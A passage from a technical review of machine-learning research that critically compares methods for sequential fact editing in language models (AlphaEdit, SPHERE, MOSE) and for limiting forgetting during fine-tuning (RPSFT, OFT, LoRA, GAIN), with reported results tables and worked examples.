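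Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and drops in performance coincided with rapid changes in energy. AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the energy steadiest. The team reports strong rank correlations between energy and each score. Changes in energy from one batch to the next also correlated with changes in efficacy and generalization, but the team doesn't report the same result for specificity, the score closest to retained knowledge.

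As in the earlier studies of energy, the correlation is weak evidence of a cause because other quantities change at the same time. Xu and colleagues saw the norm and condition number grow as additive edits accumulated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that a version of MEMIT collapsed at about 6,000 edits, just as the norm of its weights rose sharply. These experiments can't determine which quantity causes the damage, or whether all of them result from the weights moving too far.

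### What the energy theorem proves

The SPHERE team also offer a theorem. Let D be the total squared change in a layer's outputs over a set of old inputs, and let ΔE be the change in energy. Then

D ≥ (ΔE/K)²

where K depends on the distances between the original neurons. The proof starts from the fact that the energy is a sum over pairs of neurons. If the neurons move only slightly, each pair's term changes by at most a constant times the distance that the two neurons moved. Adding up the pairs gives |ΔE| ≤ K‖ΔW‖, where ΔW is the change to the weights. The team then assumes that the old inputs are perpendicular vectors of length one, with one for every input dimension. Under that assumption D is exactly ‖ΔW‖², and the theorem follows.

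Real keys don't fit the team's assumption, because some directions are common in ordinary text and others are rare. This is why AlphaEdit looks for unused directions. Under the assumption, every change to the weights counts as damage, including the change that stores the new fact, so the theorem is really about how far the weights have moved. If the neurons have equal length and are all perpendicular to each other, a 10% change in energy implies that the weights have moved by at least 3.5% of their size. The proof also uses the neurons' raw weight vectors, whereas hyperspherical energy is defined on vectors scaled to length one, so lengthening a neuron is enough to change the energy in the theorem.

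A large change in energy means that outputs have changed, but outputs can also change while energy stays constant. In the earlier two-by-two example, an input-side rotation by 90 degrees turned the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, −1) and (1, −1). The distance between the neurons is still 1, so ΔE is zero and the theorem's lower bound on D is also zero, but D is 6, twice the squared size of W.

### SPHERE's projection

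SPHERE takes the correction ΔW from any additive method and replaces it with

ΔW(I − αQQᵀ)

The columns of Q are the input directions to which W responds most strongly. The team adds directions until they account for half of the sum of W's squared singular values. With α = 1, the projection would remove the part of the correction that lies along these directions. The team uses 0.5 with AlphaEdit and 0.8 with other methods, so the projection only weakens it. If the only protected direction is (1, 0), for example, a row (2, 2) of the correction becomes (1, 2) at α = 0.5. (Some methods for training reasoning protect principal directions too.)

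The team proves that the projection never lengthens the change to any neuron, which lowers the upper limit on the change in energy. Halving the whole correction would also lower that limit, so the proof gives no reason to single out the principal directions. Comparing SPHERE with a version that shrinks every edit evenly could provide a reason, but the team didn't do this.

In the main experiment, they added SPHERE to AlphaEdit and edited facts in batches of 100. The arrows show the change from AlphaEdit alone to AlphaEdit with SPHERE:

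| Model and dataset | Edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Specificity before editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, ZsRE | 15,000 | 86.6 → 90.0 | 81.3 → 84.7 | 28.8 → 45.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, CounterFact | 15,000 | 4.4 → 52.9 | 1.7 → 32.1 | 0.6 → 5.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 5,000 | 42.0 → 70.0 | 40.0 → 65.4 | 13.9 → 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 5,000 | 43.9 → 60.8 | 24.4 → 29.2 | 2.3 → 3.8 | 15.1 |

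The 12 gains average 16.41 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 16.41% improvement over the best baseline. About 40% of the total comes from the CounterFact run on Llama-3, where AlphaEdit had already collapsed. AlphaEdit wasn't always the best baseline. On Qwen2.5, PRUNE had higher specificity than SPHERE on both datasets.

SPHERE kept Llama-3's scores on mathematics, inference and two kinds of question answering near their original level through 15,000 edits, while scores with the other methods fell toward zero. In one example, the models were edited to place a ferry company's headquarters in Rome, then asked about its surroundings. The model edited with AlphaEdit kept repeating "Toronto" and "London", while the one edited with SPHERE wrote a coherent paragraph about Rome. Specificity on CounterFact still fell from 18.1% to 5.0%, so a model can keep its general abilities while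 losing many individual facts.

The team also added the projection to other editing methods and made 3,000 edits to Llama-3. Efficacy rose by 49%, generalization by 43% and specificity by 24%, an average gain of 38.71%. These are relative gains, so they aren't comparable with the 16.41 points in the main experiment. The projection took only 3 to 7% of the total editing time.

SPHERE's effect depends heavily on the editing method it is added to. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tests it on a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't protect earlier edits, changing one fact at a time. SPHERE delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

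### AlphaEdit's scores in different papers

The MOSE and SPHERE papers have a co-author in common, Jia-Chen Gu, but neither compares the two methods. Both include AlphaEdit, which should in principle allow an indirect comparison. These are AlphaEdit's scores in the most similar settings, along with two from *BetaEdit*:

| Source | Model and dataset | Edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
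|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 500 batches of 10 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| SPHERE team | Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 50 batches of 100 | 43.9 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 100 batches of 100 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 82.7 |
| SPHERE team | Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 50 batches of 100 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 13.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, CounterFact | 4,000 single edits | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
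| *BetaEdit* | Llama-3 8B, CounterFact | 300 single edits | 97.3 | 71.5 | 19.4 |
| *BetaEdit* | Llama-3 8B, CounterFact | 5,000 single edits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two rows have the same model, dataset and total number of facts, but AlphaEdit's efficacy differs by 50 points. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored more than twice as high in the MOSE paper after twice as many edits in batches of the same size. These gaps are much larger than MOSE's lead over AlphaEdit.

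The two definitions of specificity can explain much of the gap in the last column, but not the gap in efficacy, which both papers define in the same way. The tests in the MOSE paper may be easier to pass, since AlphaEdit's generalization there is higher after 4,000 edits than *BetaEdit* reports after only 300. Different settings for AlphaEdit could also contribute. Comparing MOSE's 98.9% with SPHERE's 52.9% on CounterFact therefore doesn't show that rotation works better.

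### Stability with and without rotation

MOSE, which uses rotations, and SPHERE, which uses additive updates, each improved on AlphaEdit in its own experiments. Rotation therefore isn't necessary for a model to keep working after thousands of edits. It might still be better, but other additive methods have also lasted well.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that editing all facts in one batch damages a model much less than editing them in sequence, and presents a sequential method that gets the same result as the batch. The method keeps a record of every key it has edited. Before adding a correction for a new key, it subtracts what the earlier corrections already contribute to that key's output. In a single layer, this gives the same weights as solving for all the facts together, apart from rounding errors.

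They also derived upper limits on how much the weights can grow after t edits. The limit is proportional to t if the method ignores earlier edits, proportional to log t if it only protects their keys, and constant for the new method. These limits assume that the corrections required by each edit stay bounded in size, an assumption that may fail once a model starts to collapse.

They applied the method to MEMIT and made 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B:

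| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Generalization (%) | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Specificity (%) | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Norm of the weights in layer 4 | 170 | 212 |

The norm in layer 4 grew by 25%, more than in the other four edited layers, while the model lost only two points on MMLU. Stability therefore does not require keeping the norm exactly constant, as MOSE does. *BetaEdit*, which repairs the leak in AlphaEdit and protects earlier edits more strictly, also worked after 10,000 single edits. On Llama-3 8B, it had 73.2% efficacy on CounterFact and 96.6% on ZsRE.

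These additive methods all limit either how much new edits disturb the outputs for old keys or how far the weights drift as edits accumulate. MOSE's objective also penalizes disturbance to old outputs. Limiting this disturbance is a more plausible common cause of stability than constant energy or a constant norm.

A cleaner test of rotation would replace R in MOSE with an unrestricted matrix, fit it to the same two errors and edit the same layers. Measuring the hyperspherical energy during MOSE's edits would also help. If the energy changed a lot while the model kept its abilities, that would be evidence against the SPHERE team's explanation. If it barely changed, that might just be because MOSE's rotations were small.

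## Fine-tuning that penalizes rotation

OFT and MOSE use rotation to change a model without damaging it. Other researchers, however, argue that ordinary fine-tuning hurts a model's performance outside its training data because it rotates the singular vectors of the weight matrices, especially those with the largest singular values. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces RPSFT, a training method that penalizes changes among these leading singular vectors.

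### A card game with changed rules

The account rests mainly on a card-game experiment. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and of Qwen2.5-7B to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that has only memorized the training rule fails. Most of the comparisons so far lack a real test of generalization like this one.

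Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose early in training and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. An early draft of the work, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* by Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), gives the scores. Llama solved 17.5% of the OOD puzzles at its peak and 9.0% at the end of supervised training. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 15.4%. With 234 test puzzles, these scores correspond to 41, 21 and 36 correct answers. Qwen's score fell less, from 19.7% to 17.1%, and then recovered fully.

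To find out what had changed, the team wrote each fine-tuned matrix as UΣVᵀ and replaced parts of it with those from an earlier checkpoint. Restoring the old singular values made almost no difference, but restoring the old directions had a large effect on Llama. In the draft, restoring only the directions with the top 20% of singular values recovered 70 to 80% of OOD performance. When the team gave the models trained with reinforcement learning the directions they had before that stage, Llama's OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

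This comparison is uneven because most small changes to a large matrix barely change its singular values, so restoring U and V undoes nearly all of the weight change, while restoring Σ undoes almost none. The experiment shows that the later weight changes made Llama perform worse, but not that rotation does more damage than other changes of the same size.

Other results from the same team fit poorly with the idea that leading directions are to blame. In the matrix they plotted, supervised training and reinforcement learning had rotated the singular vectors away from those of the starting model by almost identical angles, although the two trained models differed a lot in OOD accuracy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find a difference in the pattern of rotation.

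They also tried removing from each training step any part involving the leading directions. The top 256 input directions then turned by 0.0000 degrees in their reported measurements. Over the last five checkpoints, OOD accuracy averaged 8.5% with this protection and 5.7% without it, and accuracy under the training rule was also slightly higher with it. But OOD accuracy had reached 17.1% earlier in the protected run, so about half of it was lost while the leading directions stayed fixed. Even without protection, supervised training did not measurably turn the top eight directions, whereas reinforcement learning turned them by 0.7 degrees.

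Reinforcement learning does not always restore performance. In one series of runs on Qwen, it raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 14.1% to 19.7% when started from checkpoint 800, but lowered it from 18.0% to 8.6% when started from checkpoint 1,300. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning without prior supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a safety test fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

Jin and colleagues say their evidence falls short of a complete causal theory and call the protected version preliminary. Jin is also the contact author for RPSFT, a milder version of the same idea.

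### The curvature argument

The RPSFT paper explains forgetting with a standard approximation. If training changes the weights w by Δw, the loss on some other task becomes roughly

loss(w + Δw) ≈ loss(w) + gᵀΔw + ½ΔwᵀHΔw

where g is the gradient of that loss and H contains its curvatures. If the model already does the other task about as well as it can, g is close to zero and the last term determines the damage. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by only 0.005 in the second. Fine-tuning should therefore avoid directions of high curvature.

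H is far too large to compute for a language model. A common substitute is the Fisher information, which is built from the gradients of individual examples and is large in directions where those gradients tend to be large. Storing it in full also takes too much memory, so the paper proposes the leading singular directions as a stand-in that needs less.

To check this, they computed gradients G on a sample of examples for the query matrix in the first attention layer. They then measured how much of the gradient energy, the sum of squared entries, falls in the block that links the top r input directions to the top r output directions:

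Σ‖UᵣᵀGVᵣ‖² / Σ‖G‖²

A block with about 5% of the entries held about 20% of the energy, which is the basis for the default of 768 protected directions on each side. This default protects a larger share of smaller matrices. The block contains 3.5% of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 directions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and 14% in Qwen2.5-3B's query matrices, which have 2,048 directions.

The overlap is real but modest, since about 80% of the energy lies outside the block. The team measured it in only one matrix per model, while the method applies the same rule to matrices throughout the network. They suggest that future work concentrate on the layers with the strongest overlap.

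RPSFT trains all the weights and adds this penalty to the loss for each protected matrix:

λ‖U₀ᵀ(W − W₀)V₀‖²

W₀ is the pretrained matrix, U₀ and V₀ contain its 768 leading output and input directions, and λ is 1. The penalty shrinks changes in the block without forbidding them. In the team's simplified model, the penalty multiplies the distance moved along a coordinate by h/(h + 2λ), where h is the curvature of the training loss along that coordinate. With λ = 1, a coordinate with curvature 1 moves a third as far as it would without the penalty, and one with curvature 10 moves 83% as far. Training used 6% more GPU time and 63% more peak memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

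### Mathematics training on three models

The team fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on about 25,000 mathematical solutions, then continued with 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks and on six others, which cover science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. They call the second group out-of-distribution, but it mostly measures how much of its earlier ability the model retained. These are the average scores, in percent:

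| Model and tests | Before training | Ordinary training | With penalty | Ordinary, then RL | Penalty, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.64 | 25.70 | 26.01 | 26.99 | 27.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OOD | 41.57 | 43.31 | 43.40 | 43.89 | 45.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 36.53 | 37.81 | 39.20 | 43.24 | 45.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OOD | 54.08 | 52.66 | 53.41 | 55.15 | 56.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 26.65 | 25.65 | 26.86 | 27.73 | 28.96 |
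| Qwen2.5-3B, OOD | 47.32 | 41.12 | 42.76 | 44.04 | 45.46 |

The penalty improved both averages on every model, so it did not protect old abilities simply by making the model learn less. The size of the benefit is less impressive. On Llama, ordinary training raised the OOD score, so there was no overall loss to prevent, and the penalty added only 0.09 points. The penalty prevented about half of the loss on Qwen2.5-7B and about a quarter on Qwen2.5-3B, which forgot the most.

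The Llama result also shows when the curvature argument stops applying. The team measured the gradient term and found that mathematics training mostly moved Llama's weights in a direction that also lowered the loss on the OOD data. In the Qwen models, this effect was weaker and changed sign between layers.

These averages are noisy. On Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty's 0.75-point OOD gain comes almost entirely from instruction following and a general-knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, while scores on three of the other four tests fell. The MMLU-Pro scores are all consistent with a sample of 70 questions answered four times each, so the 3.6-point gain there would amount to 10 answers out of 280. In an earlier evaluation with one answer per question, the penalty led ordinary training by 3.6 points on Llama, 2.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-3B. With four answers per question, all three leads shrank,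 and the one on Llama nearly disappeared. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

The results after reinforcement learning are more consistent. The penalized models scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on the OOD tests and 0.4 to 2.3 points higher on mathematics. Since the reinforcement learning had no penalty, this suggests that the penalized fine-tuning left the models in a better state for it.

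Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which rescales the training signal for each word by the probability the model gives that word, retained slightly more than RPSFT on both Qwen models. But the models learned less with DFT, and their mathematics scores fell below where they had started.

### How many directions to protect

The appendix reports results for different numbers of protected directions and includes a rank-32 LoRA baseline. Its OOD scores come from the one-answer evaluation, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

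| Version | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: OOD | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 55.3 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
| Ordinary training | 37.8 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 41.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 35.2 | 48.6 | 18.9 | 41.1 |
| 256 directions protected | 38.6 | 52.9 | 26.0 | 44.2 |
| 768 directions protected | 39.2 | 53.2 | 26.0 | 45.2 |
| 2,048 directions protected | 38.4 | 54.6 | 24.0 | 43.0 |
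| All directions protected | 37.1 | 55.2 | 18.2 | 41.1 |

Protecting every direction is the same as penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With λ = 1, this kept almost all of Qwen's old ability but prevented most of the learning, especially on Llama. The team did not try it with a smaller λ, which would allow more learning. They also did not test protecting 768 random directions or the 768 weakest. The sweep shows that a moderate restriction works better than none or a very tight one, but not that the leading directions are the right ones to restrict. SPHERE, which weakens fact edits along leading directions, also lacks a control that uses other directions.

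LoRA did poorly in this comparison, but it was probably badly tuned. The paper lists one learning rate, 0.000001, for every method in the supervised stage. The best rate Lee and colleagues found for LoRA on Gemma-3-1B was more than 600 times higher. A low rate would explain why LoRA learned so little on Llama, though not why it lost 6.6 points on Qwen's OOD tests. The paper also gives a formula for adding the penalty to LoRA, but the team did not test it.

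### Two senses of preserving geometry

A small example shows how OFT and RPSFT can both claim to preserve a model's geometry. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and its singular directions are the two axes. An input-side rotation by 11.4 degrees changes the rows to (1.96, −0.40) and (0.20, 0.98). Multiplying W by 1.1 instead changes them to (2.2, 0) and (0, 1.1). With λ = 1, the penalties are:

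| Change | Singular values | Angle between neurons | Penalty with both directions protected | Penalty with only the leading direction protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 11.4° | 2, 1 | 90° | 0.20 | 0.0016 |
| Scaling by 1.1 | 2.2, 1.1 | 90° | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rotation fully preserves everything OFT is meant to preserve, but when both directions are protected, its penalty is four times that of the scaling, which rotates nothing. OFT keeps the relations among the neurons but changes the input directions they respond to. RPSFT is meant to keep the strongest of those directions, and the outputs they lead to, where they were after pretraining.

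The last column shows that "rotation-preserving" is a loose name. When only the leading direction is protected, tilting it toward the unprotected one adds almost no penalty, while scaling it adds 25 times as much. The penalty covers only the block that links protected inputs to protected outputs, and a small tilt out of that block hardly changes its entries. RPSFT therefore restricts stretching and turning among the protected directions, but does little to stop the whole group from tilting. The penalty still reduces rotation in practice, as measured in the top 512 output directions after training.

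Scaling also happens in practice. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor throughout a model. RPSFT would penalize this scaling even though it doesn't rotate any directions.

Rotating a singular vector also doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior. The appendix of the early draft by Jin and colleagues gives the example of two consecutive matrices with no nonlinearity between them, y = W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, where R is a rotation, rotates singular vectors in both matrices but leaves y unchanged because RᵀR = I. This can happen with the value and output matrices inside an attention head. RPSFT can therefore penalize changes that have no effect on the model's behavior.

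### When a rotation satisfies both

For an input-side rotation, W − W₀ equals W₀(R − I), and the penalty with λ = 1 becomes

‖Σ₀V₀ᵀ(R − I)V₀‖²

where Σ₀ contains the protected singular values. The penalty is exactly zero if R leaves every protected input direction in place and rotates only the others. Such a rotation also keeps the singular values and the angles between neurons, so it satisfies both views completely. LOFT, which lets the user choose the subspace to rotate, could in principle work this way.

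A rotation that turns protected directions still has a small penalty if its angle is small, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the angle. In the example with both directions protected, reducing the angle from 11.4 to 1.1 degrees reduces the penalty from 0.20 to about 0.002. When the angle is small, the protection comes from staying close to the starting weights, as in the argument about hyperspherical energy.

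Ordinary block-diagonal OFT generally rotates leading and trailing singular directions alike, because it groups inputs by their position in the layer and not by singular value. PSOFT does the opposite of RPSFT by rotating only within the principal subspace. With no more than 768 directions in that subspace, all of the change falls inside the block that RPSFT protects. PSOFT's good commonsense scores don't show which approach is right, because they measure learning and not retention.

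### Evidence that bears on both views

No published experiment appears to compare RPSFT with OFT or another rotation method. In the closest test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with six adapters, including OFT and HRA, and then restored parts of each trained matrix to their pretrained state. Restoring the components with the largest singular values reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring those with middle or the smallest values. This held for all six adapters on both language models and image generators, even in cases where restoring the largest components changed the weights less.

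That supports RPSFT's choice of directions, including for models trained by rotation. The same experiments are evidence against the geometric argument for OFT. LoRA and the other additive methods also kept hyperspherical energy almost constant, with an average change below 0.01% at the largest adapter sizes, and preserving the pretrained geometry more exactly was not reliably associated with less forgetting.

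But restoring directions after training differs from protecting them during training. Zhao and colleagues recovered very little when they restored exact orthogonality only at the end of a run. Li and colleagues found that PiSSA stores much of what it learns in the leading components, so restoring them can undo the new skill along with the damage. For the other adapters, the components that mattered for the new task varied with the model, the task and the adapter's size.

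Huang and colleagues' benchmark included KeepLoRA, a LoRA variant that keeps its updates away from the principal subspace. With similar parameter budgets, KeepLoRA's general scores were within a point of OFT's in three of four settings. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B trained on medicine, the general score was 47.1 with KeepLoRA and 42.4 with OFT. But KeepLoRA learned less than OFT in three of the four settings. After mathematics training, the small Llama model's mathematics score fell from 27.8 to 15.2 with KeepLoRA and rose to 30.6 with OFT. The benchmark's shared learning rate may have suited OFT better.

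A direct test would add RPSFT's penalty to OFT. If OFT then caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning, preserving the angles between neurons would not be enough to limit forgetting, and the leading directions would also need protection. The test should include a comparison with an equally strong penalty on random directions, to separate the effect of choosing the leading directions from the effect of changing the weights less.

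## Forgetting under additive and multiplicative adapters

LoRA also has a reputation for preserving old abilities, largely because of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). The paper reports how models scored on tests of their earlier abilities after training on code and mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of code, they scored 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with rank-256 LoRA. After instruction tuning on code, they scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. After instruction tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with LoRA.

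LoRA also learned less, as the title states, so the two methods were not compared at equal learning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found a better overall trade-off for full fine-tuning, but it reproduces the 2024 result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* compared the methods at equal learning on two tests besides MMLU. On science questions, both methods learned 104 new answers, while full fine-tuning lost 88 old ones and LoRA lost 79. On commonsense questions, both learned 86, while full fine-tuning lost 163 and LoRA lost 164.

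The low rank may not be what protects the model from forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports a BERT experiment in which forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. It also tested ordinary training with parts of the model frozen. Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the final classifier caused about as little forgetting as LoRA. LoRA and full fine-tuning also both used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA.

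### Scaling weights without rotating them

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, argue that forgetting comes from adding to the weights, and that multiplying them avoids it. Their method, GAIN, doesn't rotate anything. It replaces W with

W′ = WS

where S is a diagonal matrix of trainable factors that all start at 1. Each factor strengthens or weakens one input for every neuron in the layer. (Yao and colleagues write SW for their main version because they treat inputs as rows.) This is what remains of DoRA if one removes the low-rank part and trains only the column lengths. GAIN scales the inputs to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the inputs to the second feed-forward matrix.

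They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on eight kinds of text in a row, including medical abstracts, financial text and fiction. The table gives average changes in perplexity relative to the pretrained model, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Learning rate | Each domain, just after training on it (%) | Seven earlier domains, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN | 0.001 | −10.8 | −10.5 |
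| GAIN-FFN | 0.001 | −17.9 | −12.9 |
| GAIN-FFN | 0.003 | −21.9 | −6.7 |
| GAIN-FFN | 0.01 | −22.5 | +13.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 (five times as many steps) | 0.0003 | −17.6 | +7.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.001 | −21.4 | +17.9 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.001 | −22.6 | +14.5 |

Yao and colleagues say that GAIN improves performance on earlier domains, but most of that improvement came when the model trained on those domains. On the seven earlier domains, GAIN initially lowered perplexity by an average of 11.1%, and perplexity was still 10.5% below the pretrained model's at the end. LoRA initially lowered perplexity by 21.4% but finished 17.9% above the pretrained model.

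The fairest comparison is between GAIN-FFN at 0.003 and rank-1 LoRA at 0.001, because they learned about equally well. GAIN-FFN kept part of what it had gained on earlier domains, while LoRA lost more than it had gained. But LoRA was tested only in the attention layers, not in the feed-forward matrix that GAIN-FFN scales.

The results on larger models are less convincing. LoRA reportedly made performance on earlier domains 18 to 36% worse across five models, but the learning rate of 0.001 was probably too high for several of them. In a separate test with one round of medical training, LoRA at that rate made Mistral-7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-2 70B worse at predicting medical text. At 0.0003, LoRA improved all three by 3.7 to 4.1%, compared with 1.3 to 3.1% for GAIN, and neither method raised perplexity on unrelated passages.

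Other results in the paper show that additive updates don't have to cause forgetting. In a run with the domains in a slightly different order, rank-8 LoRA was also trained on 16 stored text sequences from each earlier domain. It improved new domains by 22.4% and finished 13.7% better on earlier ones, compared with 17.3% and 13.4% for GAIN-FFN without stored text. LoRA with a penalty on changing parameters that mattered for earlier domains had corresponding gains of 21.5% and 5.3%, close to those of GAIN-FFN at its higher learning rate. After 19 domains, even plain LoRA finished 2.0% better than the pretrained model on the earlier ones, although GAIN-FFN finished 14.7% better. GAIN-FFN's advantage is that it needs neither stored text nor a record of when one domain ends and the next begins.

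Training with scaling methods can also fail to improve performance on the target domain. (IA)³, an older method that scales activations, did well in the GAIN experiments, finishing 14.2% better on earlier domains. But in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with (IA)³ slightly lowered its mathematics score and lowered its general ability by 2.3 points. Training on medicine lowered the medical score from 46.4 to 30.1.

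### What the column-space argument rules out

Yao and colleagues explain GAIN's retention with a proposition about column spaces. The column space of W is the set of all outputs the layer can produce. Each column of WS is a multiple of a column of W, so scaling by nonzero factors leaves the column space unchanged. Input-side rotations also leave it unchanged, but LoRA can add outputs that W cannot produce.

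However, this difference disappears when W has full rank and at least as many inputs as outputs, because W can then already produce every possible output. GAIN-FFN scales two matrices in GPT-2 Large, one with 1,280 inputs and the other with 5,120, and both have 1,280 outputs. Trained matrices of these shapes normally have full rank, so the proposition probably does not distinguish GAIN from LoRA in these experiments.

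Preserving the column space is also not enough to prevent forgetting. At a learning rate of 0.01, some of GAIN-FFN's factors became negative. The team acknowledges that this still preserves the column space, yet perplexity on earlier domains finished 13.5% above its pretrained level. They attribute this to unstable training, which may be right, but then the protection at lower learning rates must come from something other than the preserved column space.

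The paper also claims that scaling leaves W's leading singular directions unchanged, which is wrong in general. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) has (1, 0) as its strongest output direction. Doubling the first column gives rows (4, 2) and (−2, 1) and turns that direction by 19 degrees.

The team's own measurements show the same thing. After all eight domains, they compared the ten strongest output directions of the adapted attention matrices with the original ones, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same subspace:

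| Method | Overlap with the original directions | Change in the weights (% of their size) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.91 | 10 |
| GAIN | 0.88 | 14 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 0.56 | 23 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.53 | 24 |

If the claim were true, GAIN would score exactly 1. It disturbs the leading directions much less than LoRA, but it also moves the weights about half as far, and a smaller change would probably turn those directions less. The team did not compare the methods at equal distances.

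This overlap would be a poor guide to forgetting under OFT. An input-side rotation never changes the output directions, so the overlap is always 1, even for a random rotation that ruins the model.

### Sequences of tasks and the effect of rank

Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained image classifiers on four tasks in a row: bird species, land use, natural scenes and sports. They included WeGeFT, which builds its update from combinations of the pretrained weights, and LoRETTA, which compresses its update into a chain of small tensors. Average forgetting, in percentage points of accuracy, was:

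| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| LoRETTA | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| WeGeFT | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The methods learned almost equally well here. Adding the forgotten accuracy back to the final scores gives an average best accuracy of about 97 to 98% for every method on both models.

On ViT-Base, LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning, the reverse of the 2024 result. The researchers credit WeGeFT's low forgetting to its alignment with the pretrained weights. But LoRETTA, which has no such alignment, forgot slightly less on ViT-Base, and plain LoRA forgot the least on ViT-Large. Only PiSSA, which trains the principal subspace directly, gave a consistent result, forgetting the most on both models.

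Ahmad and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot less at higher ranks on ViT-Base, whereas the 2024 paper found that it forgot more. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* argues that rank hardly matters when successive tasks use very different gradient directions. On synthetic tasks, forgetting varied by only 0.8% of its average between ranks 1 and 32. On real tasks, where the paper tests only ranks 4, 8 and 16, it varied by 10 to 19%. For image classification, forgetting at those ranks was 8.6%, 13.5% and 12.7%. The increase of more than half between ranks 4 and 8 is hard to describe as no effect, although results varied by two to three points between seeds. In the GAIN experiments, forgetting was about the same at ranks 1, 8 and 16.

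Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure different kinds of forgetting. The 2024 paper measures the loss of abilities from pretraining, which a larger update can damage more. The image-classification studies measure the loss of tasks the adapter learned earlier, and a higher rank may let it learn new tasks without overwriting those.

### The output head

The output head, a language model's last layer, turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. LoRA usually leaves it frozen, while full fine-tuning trains it. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) argue that much of the forgetting happens in the output head.

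Each token has its own row of weights in the output head. When the model reads a context with internal state h, training pushes the row of the correct next token toward h and every other row away from it. If the model is training on Korean text, many English tokens are never the correct answer, so their rows only move away. These pushes are tiny but consistently go in the same direction.

The Adam optimizer turns these tiny gradients into large updates. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore produces a step of about 91% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces that step to about 0.1%, while a steady gradient of 10⁻³ still produces a step of about 91%.

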